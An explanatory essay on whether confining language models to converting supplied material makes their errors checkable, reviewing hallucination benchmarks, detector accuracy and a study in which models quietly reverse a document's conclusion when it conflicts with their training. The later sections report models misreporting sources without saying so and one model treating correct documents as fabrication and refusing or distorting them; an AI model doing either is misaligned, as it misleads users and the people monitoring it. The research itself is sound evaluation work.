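# Does restricting language models to transforming supplied material make their errors checkable?

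## The proposal to use language models only as converters of supplied material

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it so that people find its answers useful. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. They answer almost any question fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers call this *hallucination*, and much of the work on it tries to improve the model itself, through better data or further training.

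In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that scientists should stop treating language models as stores of fact. In *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, a short article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, they proposed that the user supply already vetted facts and ask the model only to put them into another form. A person can then compare the output with the input.

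The proposal raises three distinct questions: whether models make fewer errors when they work from supplied material, whether a reader could find the errors that remain, and whether readers do find them, given that people often skip the check. Evidence on one question does little to answer the other two.

### The argument and its example

Mittelstadt and colleagues begin with how developers build language models. Prediction favours whatever appears often in the training text, so an answer reflects a rough consensus of the internet, including jokes and fiction. Developers then have people rate the model's answers and adjust the model towards the ones raters prefer. Raters will mark down an obvious untruth, but they cannot judge claims outside their expertise, so they end up rewarding answers that sound right. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that when a model is dependable on easy questions,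 users learn to stop doubting it on hard ones.

Mittelstadt told Euronews that his main concern was output that is "slightly wrong or slightly biased", or that only a specialist would recognise as wrong (Duboust, 2023, *'Unreliable research assistant'*). Checking the output against the supplied material would not address this concern if it revealed only glaring mistakes.

The proposal's term, "zero-shot translation", already had a technical meaning. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), it refers to translation between two human languages that the system never saw paired in training. The proposal uses the term more broadly. "Translation" means any transformation of information from one form to another, and "zero-shot" means that the user picks the material and the subject, and the model was not trained specifically for either. A plainer name is *transformation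 task*, meaning a task whose output should contain only what the supplied material contains, in another form.

The tasks they propose are mostly modest. A model could expand bullet points into prose for a report, write code to plot a particular graph from a dataset, or reword a technical text for the public. They see the most promise in what they call data plumbing, which means reformatting data as it passes between machines that are nearly compatible. Laboratories need this because they buy their equipment piecemeal.

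The argument starts from source material that a person has checked and knows to be accurate. The person asks the model only to change the material's form, so a correct output adds no information. The person can then compare the two texts to find and remove anything in the output that has no counterpart in the source, and what remains is accurate because the source was.

Their worked example concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. On 1 October 2023 they sent two prompts to ChatGPT 3.5. The first, from an imagined user A, asked for a summary of the law, and the response wrongly made explicit consent a requirement for processing personal data. The second, from an imagined user B, contained a vetted list of facts and asked the model to turn it into a summary. The list included the legal grounds for processing, which they had adapted from guidance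 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The second response correctly gave consent as one ground among several.

This is weak evidence, and the authors offer it as an illustration. One prompt of each kind cannot show how often either kind fails. The example also bears only on whether errors become rarer, because user B received a correct answer and nobody had to find a mistake in it. If the summary had repeated user A's error, user B could have spotted it by glancing at the list, which is short and has consent as just one item. That is close to the easiest kind of check. User A could have looked up the same ICO guidance afterwards. The method changes the order of work, since the user has to find a reliable source before asking and so already has it when the answer arrives.

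Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell vary in how much they claim for this method. Their strongest claim is that "zero-shot translation can ensure LLMs tell the truth". Earlier in the same article, they deny that it is a "silver bullet" and concede that it "relies on knowledge of the world" and that false information can "still creep into responses even in apparently well-defined tasks". In the university's press release, *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* (2023), they claimed only that the method makes output "easier to check", which is much easier to defend.

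The concession about knowledge of the world applies to every conversion, because each one draws on something outside the source. Rewording a technical text in plain language requires knowing what the technical terms mean, which the text itself seldom explains. A request in English for a few lines of Python contains no Python, so the model must already know the language. The rule therefore has to be that the model adds no new claims, which is harder to enforce than a rule that it adds nothing. One example in the proposal is code for an obscure software library, where models sometimes write plausible calls to functions that do not exist. The suggested remedy is to put the library's documentation into the prompt as well, which amounts to enlarging the source until it covers whatever the task needs.

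Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have not since presented zero-shot translation as a complete solution. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they described models as "incidental truth tellers", argued that most technical fixes help only in part, and sought a legal remedy. The abstract of a related University of Bristol talk, *Do large language models have a duty to tell the truth?*, still includes zero-shot translation, now as a prompting method to "better align" output with verified information.

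Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, which builds software for libraries, reached a similar view by different reasoning. Its head argued in a blog post that models are "universal translators" because they represent words, images and sounds as points in one mathematical space and can move from any input to any output. On this view, many of the most promising uses look like translation, such as turning an English comment into a working function or a photograph into a description for a blind reader. The lab's head added that "universal" does not mean accurate.

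The Harvard sense of the word is wider than the Oxford one, since the post counts the step from an X-ray to a diagnosis as a translation. But a diagnosis is not written out in the image the way the legal grounds are in the ICO's list, so only someone who can read X-rays could check it against the image.

The lab's head also tried checking on a small scale while preparing slides for a conference in Argentina. The author, who spoke no Spanish, had a model translate each block of text into Spanish and then back into English. If the English survived the round trip, the Spanish was probably intelligible. On one slide, the model translated a library's "patrons" as *mecenas*, a word for people who sponsor the arts. A round trip can easily hide this error, because *mecenas* translates back into English as "patrons"; the author caught it by becoming suspicious and asking further questions. A linguistics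 professor who worked on a later version of the talk observed that the program produced nonsense for terms such as "loss leader", where a human translator would have stopped to ask. During breaks in other people's talks, the speech recognition software turned background noise into sentences that nobody had spoken.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

Some fixed terms help in comparing cases as different as slides and legal summaries. The *source* is the material supplied to the model, against which a person or a program compares the output. A claim is *supported* if the source states it or plainly entails it. An output is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. Take this invented source, a note on a medical trial:

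> The trial enrolled 120 adults with mild asthma. Over eight weeks, patients on the new inhaler had fewer night-time attacks than patients on the old one. Four patients on the new inhaler withdrew because of palpitations.

Three one-sentence summaries of it go wrong in three ways.

| Output | Fault | What a reader must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 120 children with mild asthma. | Contradiction | Find the sentence on the same point and notice the conflict |
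| Patients who took the new inhaler twice a day had fewer night-time attacks than those on the old one. | Unsupported addition | Search the whole source and establish that it gives no dosage |
| Among 120 adults with mild asthma, those on the new inhaler had fewer night-time attacks over eight weeks than those on the old one. | Omission | Start from the source and ask of each item whether the summary needed it |

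The dosage is an *unsupported inference*, a claim that the source does not support and that the model adds by drawing its own conclusion or using background knowledge. The dosage may be right, since twice a day is common for an inhaler. The last summary contains nothing false or unsupported, but it has an *omission*, which means it leaves out something in the source that the reader needs, here the patients who withdrew. Whether this counts as a fault depends on the reader. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about the palpitations, but a clerk counting trials does not.

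The last column of the table shows why omissions are a difficulty for the Oxford argument. Striking out whatever lacks a counterpart in the input requires checking each part of the output against the source. This can reveal contradictions and additions but not omissions, because omitted material leaves nothing in the output to check.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its source, which is different from truth, its agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that some researchers treated the source as the standard of fact, which makes "factual" and "faithful" mean the same. The survey keeps the two words separate, as does *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), which counts an output that departs from its input as unfaithful even if it is correct.

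Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim for which the reference text does not provide sufficient evidence. It is factually wrong if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if it contains a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue. The two tests give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail attached. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, which makes the answer unfaithful but not factually wrong. Valjakka and colleagues studied short quiz-like questions, where this difference is a problem because graders mark down good answers. They note that for summaries, one often wants to measure faithfulness.

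A later change in the law has made the GDPR example a better illustration of the point. In 2023 the ICO guidance gave six lawful bases for processing personal data. Parliament then added a seventh, "recognised legitimate interest", which took effect on 5 February 2026 according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The current version of the ICO's *A guide to lawful basis* lists seven. A summary of the 2023 list that gives six bases is still faithful to the list, but it is now false as an account of British law. If a model with more recent training text wrote "seven", it would be right about the law but unfaithful to the list, and a careful reader comparing the two would mark the correct number as an error.

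Checking an output against its source does not catch errors in the source itself. The Oxford argument allows for this by requiring a vetted source, but vetting is a judgement made at one point in time and may become outdated.

### Four conditions for a useful check

A *check* is any procedure, by a person or a program, that compares an output with its source and accepts or rejects it. When a check passes a faulty output, the result is a *false acceptance*. An output is *checkable* if a check can reveal its errors at a cost its user can bear. Supplying a source does not guarantee this. At least four things have to hold:

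1. The source is at hand when somebody checks.
2. "Matches the source" has a definite meaning, so that two competent people would usually reach the same verdict.
3. The comparison is affordable.
4. The comparison reveals the kinds of error that occur.

The proposal ensures that the person who writes the prompt has the source, but it does less for people who receive the output later. A colleague who receives only the finished summary is in much the same position as user A.

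"Match" is harder to define than it sounds. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a class, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that do not follow from the document alone but do follow from it together with outside knowledge. Annotators may disagree about these sentences because nobody has settled how much outside knowledge is permissible. Given the asthma note, hardly anyone would object to a sentence saying that the trial lasted about two months. A strict reader might object to one saying that some patients stopped because of a heart symptom, since that takes a little medical knowledge. Almost everyone would reject a sentence that named the drug in the inhaler by guessing from the palpitations. No obvious point separates supported sentences from unsupported ones, so a check needs a stated rule before it can produce consistent verdicts.

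The time needed to check an output depends mostly on the length of the source and the kind of error. A reader can confirm a contradiction from one passage, but must check the whole source to confirm that a claim was added. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of document-based answers, includes documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 24,000 English words. Reading that much takes well over an hour. If a user must do so to trust a one-page summary, the model has saved some typing but no reading, and the time spent checking should be compared with the time needed to write the summary by hand.

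The Oxford argument mostly takes the last condition for granted. In the earlier example, the code calls a function that does not exist. Comparing the code with the English request does not reveal this error, because the request never mentioned functions. Running the code reveals it immediately, and if the program was translated from an older one, a reviewer can also run both and compare the results. Prose has no equivalent test. The errors that a comparison can catch therefore have to be established for each kind of task, and a method that detects contradictions well may miss nearly all omissions.

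### One unsupported claim spoils the whole

Reported error rates also depend heavily on the unit of counting. Jacovi and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if every claim in it has support in the prompt or needs none. Under this severe *all-or-nothing rule*, one informative claim without support makes the entire answer inaccurate.

Suppose that each sentence of a summary has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* sentences are supported is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 55% for a 30-sentence summary. At 99% per sentence, the figure rises to 74%, and at 99.9% to 97%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that misreads one number may repeat the mistake in several sentences. When errors cluster like this, more summaries are fully supported at the same average error rate.

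Under the same assumptions, nearly three quarters of the summaries that fail contain exactly one bad sentence and 29 good ones. Spot-checking a few sentences will usually miss the bad one.

Published scores look less alarming once one knows that a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 74.2% on a later version of the same test, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with language models doing the grading. If the answers ran to 30 sentences and errors were independent, about 99% of sentences would be supported. The per-sentence figure is more useful to someone who plans to verify every sentence anyway, but anyone who wants to forward the summary unread, or hopes that a method will "ensure" truth, needs the figure for the whole answer.

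The rule has the side effect of favouring brevity. With the same 98% per sentence, a summary of ten sentences passes 82% of the time, and one that makes almost no claims nearly always passes. To counter this, Jacovi and colleagues added a separate test that disqualifies evasive answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This is faithful to the company's financial report but useless to the person who asked.

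## Summaries of a single supplied document

The simplest transformation task is summarizing a single document. In 2020, Maynez and three colleagues published a study of hallucination in machine-written summaries, which *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) describes as the first large-scale study of the problem. They found that hallucination was common and that ROUGE, the standard score at the time, did not track it. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The calculation doesn't use the source document, so a summary can gain points for an invented detail if the human summary contains the same one.

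The human summaries were probably part of the problem. Katwe and colleagues sampled fifty articles from XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and found that 39% of the words in the human summaries did not occur in the article. The figure was 17% in a collection from CNN and the Daily Mail. Many of those words are harmless paraphrase, but training a model on these articles and summaries rewards it for writing things the article does not contain.

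### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known current test is a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes about half of the new articles as easy, including a first-person feature about panic attacks. The hard half includes a manual explaining which pins on an electronic device determine how it starts up.

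Every model receives every article with the same prompt, which asks for a concise and factual summary no longer than a fifth of the original. The prompt adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." These instructions state the Oxford rule about as strictly as possible. A second model, Vectara's own detector, then compares each summary with its article and produces a score between 0 and 1. Vectara marks the summary as hallucinated if the score is below 0.5, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries marked this way.

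The lowest rate in November 2025 was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, released just before the results, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Developers have since released newer models.

Three months earlier, on the original articles, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had shown hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1% for the best models. The difference lies mainly in the articles. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the median article in the old set had about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 or fewer. A person can check a summary of a 42-word article in seconds and hardly needs one. In the new set, Vectara found that rates rose with both the length and the difficulty of the article.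 A rate near 1% therefore describes summaries of short passages, and it would be a mistake to expect it for a contract or a patient's file.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that some models hallucinated more on shorter passages in summaries from the old set. They read a sample of these summaries and found that the models had often added information from outside the passage.

Vectara's rate, like the FACTS scores, counts whole texts rather than single claims. At 3.3%, about one summary in thirty contains something the detector rejects, but the rate doesn't measure how much. Omissions don't affect it. Vectara also excludes refusals, which could make a model that declines the hardest articles look more accurate. To guard against this, it publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the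 time.

With this many articles, the sampling error on the 3.3% figure is less than half a percentage point either way. The detector is the larger source of uncertainty. Vectara sells it, along with a product that corrects hallucinations, so the company benefits from high hallucination rates. The announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both products. But Vectara's own researchers wrote much of the published criticism of the detector, including both papers just cited.

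### FACTS Grounding and its panel of judges

For the FACTS Grounding test, Jacovi and colleagues had people write 1,719 requests about particular documents, including questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries. They kept half of the requests secret so that developers could not train on them. The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, but most are much shorter, and the average is about 2,500.

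Language models grade the answers in two stages. Judge models first check whether each answer addresses the request, which removes the evasive answers described earlier. In the original version, an answer failed this stage only if all three judges rejected it, and the stage lowered scores by one to five points. Each judge then applies the all-or-nothing rule. The tested model's score is the share of its answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

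Jacovi and colleagues used three judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own writing, a bias they measured at about 3%. The judges differed far more in severity. On the public half of the test, GPT-4o's answers scored 85.3% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 70.7% with GPT-4o as judge. A score from a single judge would have meant little unless readers knew which judge gave it.

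Cheng and colleagues kept the requests and replaced the panel with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In their December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost twenty points below GPT-5.

To choose the judges, Cheng and colleagues compared candidates with human verdicts on 320 answers. Their published precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct the counts:

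| | Of 68 answers that people rejected, the judge also rejected | Of 252 answers that people accepted, the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the faulty answers. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human graders 79% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%) or GPT-5 (72%) did. Such a judge would catch no faulty answers, so Cheng and colleagues selected judges using a measure that gives equal weight to pass and fail verdicts. On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both scored about 65 out of 100.

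These errors make it hard to read the scores as the share of answers without unsupported claims. If the judges reject good answers as often as they did in this trial, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. If they also accept bad answers as often as they did in the trial, a model whose answers were all faulty would still score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored lower than that, at 36.2%, so the judges' error rates evidently vary from model to model, and this correction is only rough. Some of the answers that people rated good and the judges rejected may also have been bad, because people tend to pass a text that is mostly correct.

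Neither test can show how much the document helps, because the same models did not answer the same requests without it. Cheng and colleagues separately test what models know from memory, but each of those questions asks for a single fact, and they kept only questions that several other models had failed, so subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless.

### FaithBench and the edges of "supported"

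Researchers measure the judges against human verdicts, but people also disagree. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench partly to record how annotators disagree. They gave summaries by ten models from Vectara's old leaderboard to eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. The annotators marked each suspect phrase and put it in one of three classes.

An *unwanted* hallucination either contradicts the passage or adds something neither supported by the passage nor otherwise known to be true. For example, one summary gives koi a weight of 1 pound, but the passage gives 1 pound for goldfish and up to 2 pounds for koi. A *benign* hallucination is clearly absent from the passage but supported by general knowledge, common sense or logic, so a reader would accept it. For example, one summary calls *Finding Dory* a film, but the passage names its director and writers and doesn't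 identify it as one. A phrase is *questionable* if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination, as when a summary describes a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late as "almost 3 hours" late.

The classes can be hard to apply. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases on 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary refers to cases "of the disease". The annotators marked this as unwanted, reasoning that the passage never mentions a disease and that a reader could not infer one with certainty. But the addition is true, almost any reader would make it, and it seems to be the same kind of addition as calling *Finding Dory* a film, so it looks benign under the written definitions.

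Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or had an unwanted hallucination. It was 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate class and benign ones were treated as clean. Some of the early disagreement arose because experienced annotators had missed errors that others saw. The disagreements that remained after discussion were more often about the rule.

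The choice of rule has a large effect on the results. GPT-4o had an unwanted hallucination in 39% of its summaries. Adding the questionable cases brings the figure to 52%, and adding the benign ones brings it to 66%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same steps lead from 49% to 84%, and its rank among the ten models drops from fourth to seventh, because it often added things that were true and harmless. Someone writing for the public might be glad of those additions. Someone who wants pure conversion, as the Oxford authors do, has to reject them. (The percentages are high because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases. They are not estimates for ordinary summaries.)

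Some passages in the old leaderboard were designed to cause mistakes by joining facts about two similar people or things. One describes Brad Wilk, the drummer of Rage Against the Machine, and then adds that Rage is a German heavy metal band, which is also true. Mistral-7B treated the two bands as one and wrote that the passage was incorrect. A reader can see this correction because the model announced it, but a model can also make corrections without saying so.

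### How reliable the detectors are

On FaithBench, automatic detectors did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector catches and the share of good ones it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The best of the twelve detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 58%. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 56% and its open version 51%.

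The selection of cases explains part of this. Bao and colleagues looked for articles with summaries on which five popular detectors had disagreed, and whenever two detectors disagree, one of them is wrong. Tamber and colleagues report results from FaithBench and three other collections. On whole summaries, the open version of Vectara's detector averaged 66%. GPT-4o had the highest average, 77%, but its scores ranged from 63% on FaithBench to 85% on another collection. A detector's performance on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

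The kind of error a detector makes also matters. A March 2026 entry in *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a Wizwand web page that collects benchmark results, shows that Vectara's detector caught only 27% of the faulty answers but never flagged a sound one. If it behaved the same way on the leaderboard's articles, a reported rate of 3.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 12%. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because detectors vary so much. But a detector with this profile would be of limited use as a check, because although its user could trust a flag, the absence of one would be almost no evidence that an answer was sound.

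Tamber and colleagues tried to improve hallucination detection with FaithJudge, a way of prompting an existing model. People first annotate several summaries of an article, marking each hallucination, its class and the relevant part of the source. The judge model then receives these annotated summaries along with a new summary of the same article. The idea is that different models tend to make mistakes in similar places when they summarize the same article, so past mistakes can help the judge find new ones.

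The test used a later version of FaithBench, with 75 articles and ten annotated summaries of each. The judge saw nine of an article's summaries and ruled on the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, set to high reasoning effort, balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with at most 69% for the same model without the examples. It still passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (about 19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. Of the 84 benign cases, on which people are similarly divided, it passed 50 and flagged 34.

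FaithJudge also ranks models more like human annotators do than Vectara's leaderboard does. When Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models, counting all three classes of hallucination, FaithJudge reversed the annotators' order for six of the 45 pairs of models, while Vectara's leaderboard reversed it for sixteen. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for a selection of models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, one of Alibaba's open models. These rates come from a mixture of tasks, so they are not comparable with Vectara's percentages.

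However, FaithJudge cannot help someone with a new document, because it needs human annotations of other summaries of that same document. Producing those annotations would take far longer than checking the one summary the person wants. The method suits researchers who compare many models on a fixed set of articles. An ordinary user has to rely on the weaker detectors or check the summary against the document themselves.

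### Whether reasoning models add more

Several of the models with high rates on Vectara's new articles are *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. One possible explanation is that a model trained to draw conclusions goes on drawing them when the task is only to condense. The evidence is mixed:

| Test | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues, answers accepted | o1-preview 61.7% | GPT-4o 78.8% |
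| Cheng and colleagues, answers accepted | o3 36.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2% | GPT-4.1 45.6% |
| Vectara, new articles, summaries rejected | Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%, GPT-5 above 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3% |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, outputs rejected | Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7%, DeepSeek-R1 9.8%, o3-mini 12.5% | GPT-4.1 11.9%, GPT-4o 15.9% |

The early OpenAI models fit the explanation. On the original FACTS test, o1-preview scored 17 points below GPT-4o, and on the later version, o3 scored 9 points below GPT-4.1. But GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4.1 on that later version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, came first. On Vectara's old articles, o3-mini at high effort was among the leaders, with a hallucination rate of 0.8%. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked GPT-5 in its thinking mode first of 37 models, but the ranking combines faithfulness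 to a source with general factual accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence.

Longer summaries could produce the same pattern, because a longer summary has more chances to include an unsupported claim. If every claim by either model had the same small chance of being unsupported, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to contain more than four times as many claims as Flash-Lite's for length alone to explain the gap between 3.3% and 13.6%. That is a large difference, but it is possible under a prompt that sets a maximum length and no minimum. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, so anyone can test this explanation.

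The detector may also treat the two groups differently. A summary that rewords heavily and combines facts from distant parts of a long article is harder for a detector to check than one that copies sentences nearly whole. If the detector wrongly rejects more of the heavily reworded summaries, a model may score worse even though it writes better. Tamber and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a program that copied out the article would have no hallucinations. Some of the rejected claims may also be sound inferences, of the kind that FaithBench's annotators called benign. These would break Vectara's instruction not to infer, but a reader who checked the summary might not object to them.

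The models in all these comparisons differ in size, age and training as well as in whether they reason, so the case that reasoning itself causes additions is weak. On the later FACTS test, o3 and GPT-5, both reasoning models from the same company, are 33 points apart, a wider gap than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o that first made the idea plausible. A proper test would run one model with reasoning on and off, on the same articles and at the same summary length, and have people grade the results.

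## Summaries of documents that contradict what the model has learned

Mistral-7B wrongly corrected the passage about the two bands, but it stated the correction openly in its output. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models change a source that conflicts with their training, and whether they disclose the change. Some models wrote summaries that looked entirely normal but stated the opposite of the document's conclusion.

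The Oxford proposal requires a vetted source, but people following it might still supply a false document, because people often need an accurate summary of something false. Examples are a lawyer reading the other side's evidence and a fact-checker collecting rumours. A true statement can also conflict with a model's training if it is newer than the training text. For example, the ICO's list of seven lawful bases would conflict with the training of a model that had only seen six.

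### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Zahraei and colleagues built FaithConflict, a collection of 940 pairs of invented documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, about 264 words long on average, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document's claim agrees with what models have learned, for example that infants should sleep on their backs, while the other's contradicts it, saying that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. The rest of the text is the same, so any consistent difference between the summaries must come from the claim.

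The pairs fall into three groups. The 386 safety pairs cover prejudice against social groups (nearly three quarters of them) and medical and scientific misinformation. Another 248 pairs concern plain facts and mathematics, such as the value of an integral. The remaining 306 concern contested questions in politics, history and science, and serve as a control because a model should have no settled answer to them. The control is imperfect because it includes a claim that the Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated, on which most models have presumably learned a definite answer.

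The study covered 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some from partway through training. Each was given a document and asked to summarize it in one sentence. A judge model then compared the summary with the document and assigned the summary to one of eight classes. A plain report of the claim and a report with a clearly separate disclaimer both count as faithful. The other six classes, including refusal, count as unfaithful. Under the stricter sense of "faithful" used earlier, a disclaimer would be an unsupported addition, and a refusal would contain nothing to object to.

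The main measure is the gap between two rates:

> gap = faithfulness rate on agreeing documents − faithfulness rate on conflicting documents

Mistakes that a model makes regardless of the claim lower both rates, so they largely cancel out in the gap between them. A gap of zero means the model reports both kinds of document equally well.

### The size of the gap

Every checkpoint had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. All of them were faithful to at least 94% of the agreeing documents, so they were clearly able to write this kind of summary. A selection shows the range:

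| Model | Faithful, agreeing documents | Faithful, conflicting documents | Gap | Gap when asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| Tulu-3 70B, before preference training | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
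| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

The figures 8B and 70B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Within a family, the larger model usually had the larger gap. The pattern is weaker across families, since DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama-3.1 70B but has a smaller gap. The document's subject mattered at least as much as the model's size, with an average gap of 30.7 points on the safety documents, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and close to zero on contested questions.

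Asking a model to reason before it summarized widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. It narrowed the gap for the four Tulu-3 checkpoints that had been through preference training. This makes it hard to accept Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning does the most damage in more heavily aligned models. Claude's gap hardly changed, but only because both rates fell sharply, to 42.4% on agreeing documents and 10.3% on conflicting ones. Claude began to treat many of the documents as parody or fabrication, including ones whose claims were correct, so a person with an accurate source could run into the same problem.

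For 65% of the conflicting documents, Claude's written reasoning included an argument that the document was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. Zahraei and colleagues consider this dangerous because the argument looks responsible to anyone monitoring the model. But it is also a useful warning for users deciding whether to trust the summary, if they see it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then change the claim without saying so.

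### Where the behaviour comes from

Earlier experiments gave conflicting answers about whether models follow a supplied text or their memory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a passage with other names, and models answered from memory 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later supplied fluent text supporting a false answer, and models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

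FaithConflict's documents are fluent and sound authoritative, so on this account models should mostly follow them. They do on contested questions, but much less on health or prejudice. The results also depend on the kind of task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model did worse when the answer had to contradict what it had learned, except in tasks that required no knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to extract a document's conclusion in the document's own words. The gap was only 2.5 points for Llama-3.1 70B and 9.0 for GPT-4o, but it was 45.4 for Claude, the largest in the study.

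Much of the gap appears during preference training, the late stage in which developers train a model to prefer the better of two answers. This stage raised the gap from 4.2 to 31.2 points in Tulu-3 70B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the smaller Tulu-3. A further stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, made little difference.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training pairs mark a faithful summary of a harmful document as the worse answer, and that the model applies this preference too widely. In one of two further experiments relevant to this explanation, they trained a model themselves, with and without the examples that a classifier labelled as safety-related. Without those examples, the gap on safety topics after preference training was 32.9 points instead of 40.4, while the gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8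 to 25.0. Safety examples therefore explain only part of the effect, unless the classifier missed many of them.

In the other experiment, they repeated preference training on the smaller Tulu-3 with pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred answer. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether retraining made the model less safe or less capable.

Adjusting the internal components of a trained model may be harder. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on components that favour either the model's memory or the supplied text. Some switched from one to the other when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly, so altering one component may not reliably make a model follow its source.

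### Telling the model to report only the document

Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test on fifteen checkpoints with an instruction to "report ONLY what the document states" and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. With this instruction, which is close to the wording of Vectara's prompt, the median improvement on conflicting documents was 8.8 points.

The instruction nearly solved the problem for some models. GPT-4o's faithfulness on conflicting documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.2% to 97.0%. Claude's rose only from 66.7% to 75.5%. Most of Claude's improvement came from mathematics, where its rate rose from 64.3% to 91.3%. Its rate was still only 39.7% on documents expressing prejudice.

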